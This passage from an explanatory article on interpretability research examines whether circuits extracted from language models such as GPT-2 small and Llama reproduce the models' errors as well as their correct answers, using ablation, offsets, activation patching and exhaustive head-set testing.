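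The results also depend on the task. In one test, a small transformer predicted the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function and was wrong on 35% of prompts. The hand-built circuit reproduced 77.1% of the model's successes and 35.8% of its errors under mean ablation. Resampling reduced the gap to 8.2 points, mainly because agreement on successes fell to 47.2%. But the EAP-IG circuit reproduced slightly more of the errors (69.4%) than of the successes (65.6%), so a circuit found by automatic search can reproduce errors about as often as successes.

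On some science questions, a circuit no longer reproduces the model's right answers more often than its errors when the two are equally close calls. A circuit with 2% of the connections in a Llama model reproduced 80.0% of the model's right answers on ARC-Challenge and 54.9% of its errors. For right answers that were as close as the errors, the figure was only 46.7%. This circuit seems to be unreliable on close calls in general. For Gemma on an easier set of questions, three larger circuits still had gaps of 15 to 21 points after matching.

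### Would a single offset do as well?

If a circuit for the indirect-object task favors the right name too strongly, one could try to correct it by adding the same number to the repeated name's logit on every prompt. Like an output bias on a yes-or-no question, this constant leaves the order of the margins across prompts unchanged. Unlike an output bias, it isn't tied to a particular token, because the repeated name may be "John" on one prompt and "Mary" on the next.

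Zhang and colleagues compared this offset with restoring heads that the hand-built circuit omits. They searched 3,574 possible additions, each one head at one position in the text, for a set that reproduced more errors while losing few successes. They selected 63 additions. They used separate prompts to choose an offset size that would lose about as many successes as the additions did, then tested everything on the 26,000 prompts with 225 errors.

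| Change to the hand-built circuit | Agreement on errors | Agreement on successes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2% | 99.34% |
| Offset toward the repeated name | 20.4% | 98.93% |
| 63 selected additions | 75.1% | 98.93% |

With either the offset or the restored heads, the circuit reproduces about 106 fewer of the model's successes. The offset makes it reproduce 14 more of the model's errors, while the restored heads make it reproduce 137 more. The offset changes the answers on the prompts where the circuit's logit difference is smallest, and the model gets most of those prompts right. The restored heads must therefore add something that varies between prompts.

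With random heads of the same structure added, the circuit reproduced between 17.3% and 41.3% of the errors, with a median of 29.3%. Making the circuit larger therefore helps somewhat, but much less than adding the selected heads. The comparison slightly favours the selected heads because the search optimised them for agreement on errors. This advantage can't explain such a large gap on prompts that the search never used.

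Other checks were mostly favourable. Under resampling, the additions raised agreement on errors from 40.9% to 60.9% and agreement on successes from 91.4% to 97.7%. But on a further 5,200 prompts, they lowered agreement on successes by 0.85 points under mean ablation, more than the 0.5 points the researchers had planned to allow.

Overall agreement would have hidden nearly all of this. By my calculation, it rises from 98.6% without the additions to 98.7% with them. A hypothetical circuit that always gave the correct answer would score higher than both, at 99.1%.

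The offset did better against another repair, in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the omitted outputs with values from prompts that the model gets wrong, instead of restoring heads. This repair improved agreement on errors, but an offset toward the repeated name reproduced at least as many errors while losing about as many successes. The replacement values may therefore have added only a general bias toward the repeated name. However, the researchers tuned these offsets on the same successes that they used for the evaluation, which gave the offsets some advantage.

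For a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on ARC-Challenge, fitting a separate constant offset for each answer letter raised a circuit's agreement on errors from 38.5% to 62.8% and on successes from 59.3% to 70.3%, measured on 169 held-out questions. The ablation may have caused the problem that the offsets fixed, because it replaced the omitted connections' values with those from prompts whose options had numbers instead of letters. That could easily disturb the model's usual preferences among the letters. If the full model has an output bias toward "A", that bias is part of how it decides, and an accurate circuit has to include it.

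### How one error arises

The restored heads let us trace an error through the model. One prompt reads "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". The hand-built circuit gives the right answer, "Sara", but GPT-2 small ranks "Courtney" higher.

In the hand-built circuit, the S-Inhibition heads read from the second "Courtney" that the name is repeated, and they steer the Name Movers to "Sara". The restored heads add information from the rest of the sentence, including the object, "bone". This changes the S-Inhibition heads' queries and therefore what they read from the second "Courtney". Their altered output then changes the Name Movers' queries, so the Name Movers attend more to "Courtney" and copy it.

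Zhang and colleagues tested these steps on all 137 errors that the additions had recovered. First they took only the change in what the S-Inhibition heads read from the repeated name and patched it into the Name Movers' queries in the hand-built circuit. This produced the model's wrong answer on 120 of the 137 prompts.

To test the role of the object, they then gave the restored heads the information those heads would have read if the object had been "snack", and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. The circuit now gave the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated this but held the S-Inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those 107 corrections disappeared, so much of the object's influence passes through these heads. A constant push toward the repeated name couldn't depend on whether the object was a bone or a snack. It is still unknown which property of the object matters.

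A second route changes how much later heads attend to the right name. On a prompt where the right answer was "Katie" but the model ranked "Vanessa" higher, five restored heads in the first layer altered the model's representation of "Katie". This made a Name Mover attend less to that position and a Negative Name Mover, which lowers the name's score, attend more. Patching in only the changed keys at the right name's position reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

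These traces explain errors that the researchers had already recovered. The other 56 errors in the test, about a quarter of the total, might have different causes.

### Searching only among the errors

Testing a circuit only on prompts that the model answers correctly can't show whether the circuit reproduces the model's errors. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) used only such prompts when they looked for indirect-object circuits. Llama-3-8B answered about 72% of the prompts correctly in one arrangement of the names, so this filter excluded about 28% of them.

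For WinoBias, a benchmark of gender stereotypes, Haklay and colleagues did the reverse, keeping only the prompts where the model gave the stereotyped answer, because they wanted to find the components responsible for the bias. In one prompt, "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them", the task is to identify who "she" is. The right answer is "doctor", because the person giving apples away is the one with too many, and the stereotyped answer is "nurse". On prompts of this type, Llama-3-8B gave the right answer 34.5% of the time and the stereotyped one 64.8% of the time.

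On such a set, the full model's average correct-minus-wrong logit difference is negative, say −2. A circuit that contained only the components for working out who had the apples might average +2. Haklay and colleagues divide the circuit's average by the model's, which would give this circuit a faithfulness score of −1. A circuit that favours the right answer therefore can't pass for a faithful one here, although it can on the indirect-object task.

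They also report how often the circuit's top token matches the model's. On this set, that rate measures how often the circuit reproduces the model's errors. Their method can keep a connection at one position in the text and remove it at another, and the resulting circuits reached high agreement with far fewer connections than circuits that treat all positions alike. Small circuits can evidently reproduce a model's errors when the search uses only examples the model gets wrong.

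But this test is one-sided too. In every prompt of this type, the stereotyped answer is the second person mentioned, whose profession is associated with women. A circuit that always promoted the second person, or such professions, would agree with the model every time. To rule this out, one would have to run the same circuit on the 34.5% of prompts that the model gets right, and on versions with the professions swapped, where "nurse" is the right answer and the model gives it 81.6% of the time.

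### What exhaustive patching can certify

Even a circuit that reproduces both the model's successes and its errors might be one of several that do. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for alternatives by testing every possible set of heads within a small pool.

The researchers took the 14 heads in GPT-2 small with the largest individual effects on the indirect-object task. They tested all 16,384 subsets of these heads on 2,048 pairs of prompts, which required over 33 million interventions. The two prompts in a pair differed only in which name was repeated, so they had opposite right answers. For each subset, the researchers replaced the heads' outputs at the last token of one prompt with their outputs on the other. The intervention succeeded if the model then preferred the other prompt's answer.

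As before, a constant push can't pass this kind of test. The table shows the success rate of the best set of each size.

| Number of heads | Best success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2% |
| 2 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 90.5% |
| 4 | 98.2% |

The best set of three consists of S-Inhibition heads and contains no Name Movers. This fits the view that Name Movers only write the answer.

This is the only set of three heads in the pool with a success rate above 90%. He and colleagues also tested every single head and every pair in the whole model, and none came close to 90%, so three is the smallest number of heads that can exceed it. A different set of three that includes heads from outside the pool might also work. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which can form 487,344 sets of three, and the pool contains only 364 of these.

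Five other models have the same architecture and differ from one another only in the random seed used for training. Each gets about 99% or more of the prompts right. In each one, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads in the whole model had a success rate above 90%. The pair's location differed between models, so we can't infer from equal accuracy which heads perform the task, or how many.

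Uniqueness in this sense applies only to the smallest set that clears a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold to 95% increases the number of heads needed to four in GPT-2 small, at least within the pool, and from two to three in two of the other models. Larger sets may also succeed, and a different kind of intervention could identify different heads.

In larger models, testing every set is impossible, so He and colleagues work with statistical guarantees. They distinguish showing that some set of at most three heads is enough from showing that no smaller set is enough. The first requires finding only one such set and testing it on enough prompts, while the second requires ruling out every smaller set. In seven instruction-tuned models, ruling out all single heads took about a thousand interventions per model, but ruling out all pairs took between 110,000 and 330,000.

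They certified 220 of 223 claims of the first kind, each with at most a 5% chance of error. The usual practice of estimating success rates from a fixed batch of prompts was much less reliable. Claims about the GPT-2 models that were false by half a percentage point passed this check 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000. The risk is greatest when a success rate is close to the threshold, as with GPT-2 small's 90.5%.

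These guarantees don't cover the model's errors. An intervention counts as a success if it produces the right answer to the other prompt, even if the model itself would have gotten that prompt wrong. GPT-2 small was right on 99.6% of these prompts, so a set of heads could clear the 90% threshold without carrying any of the information that leads to the model's mistakes.
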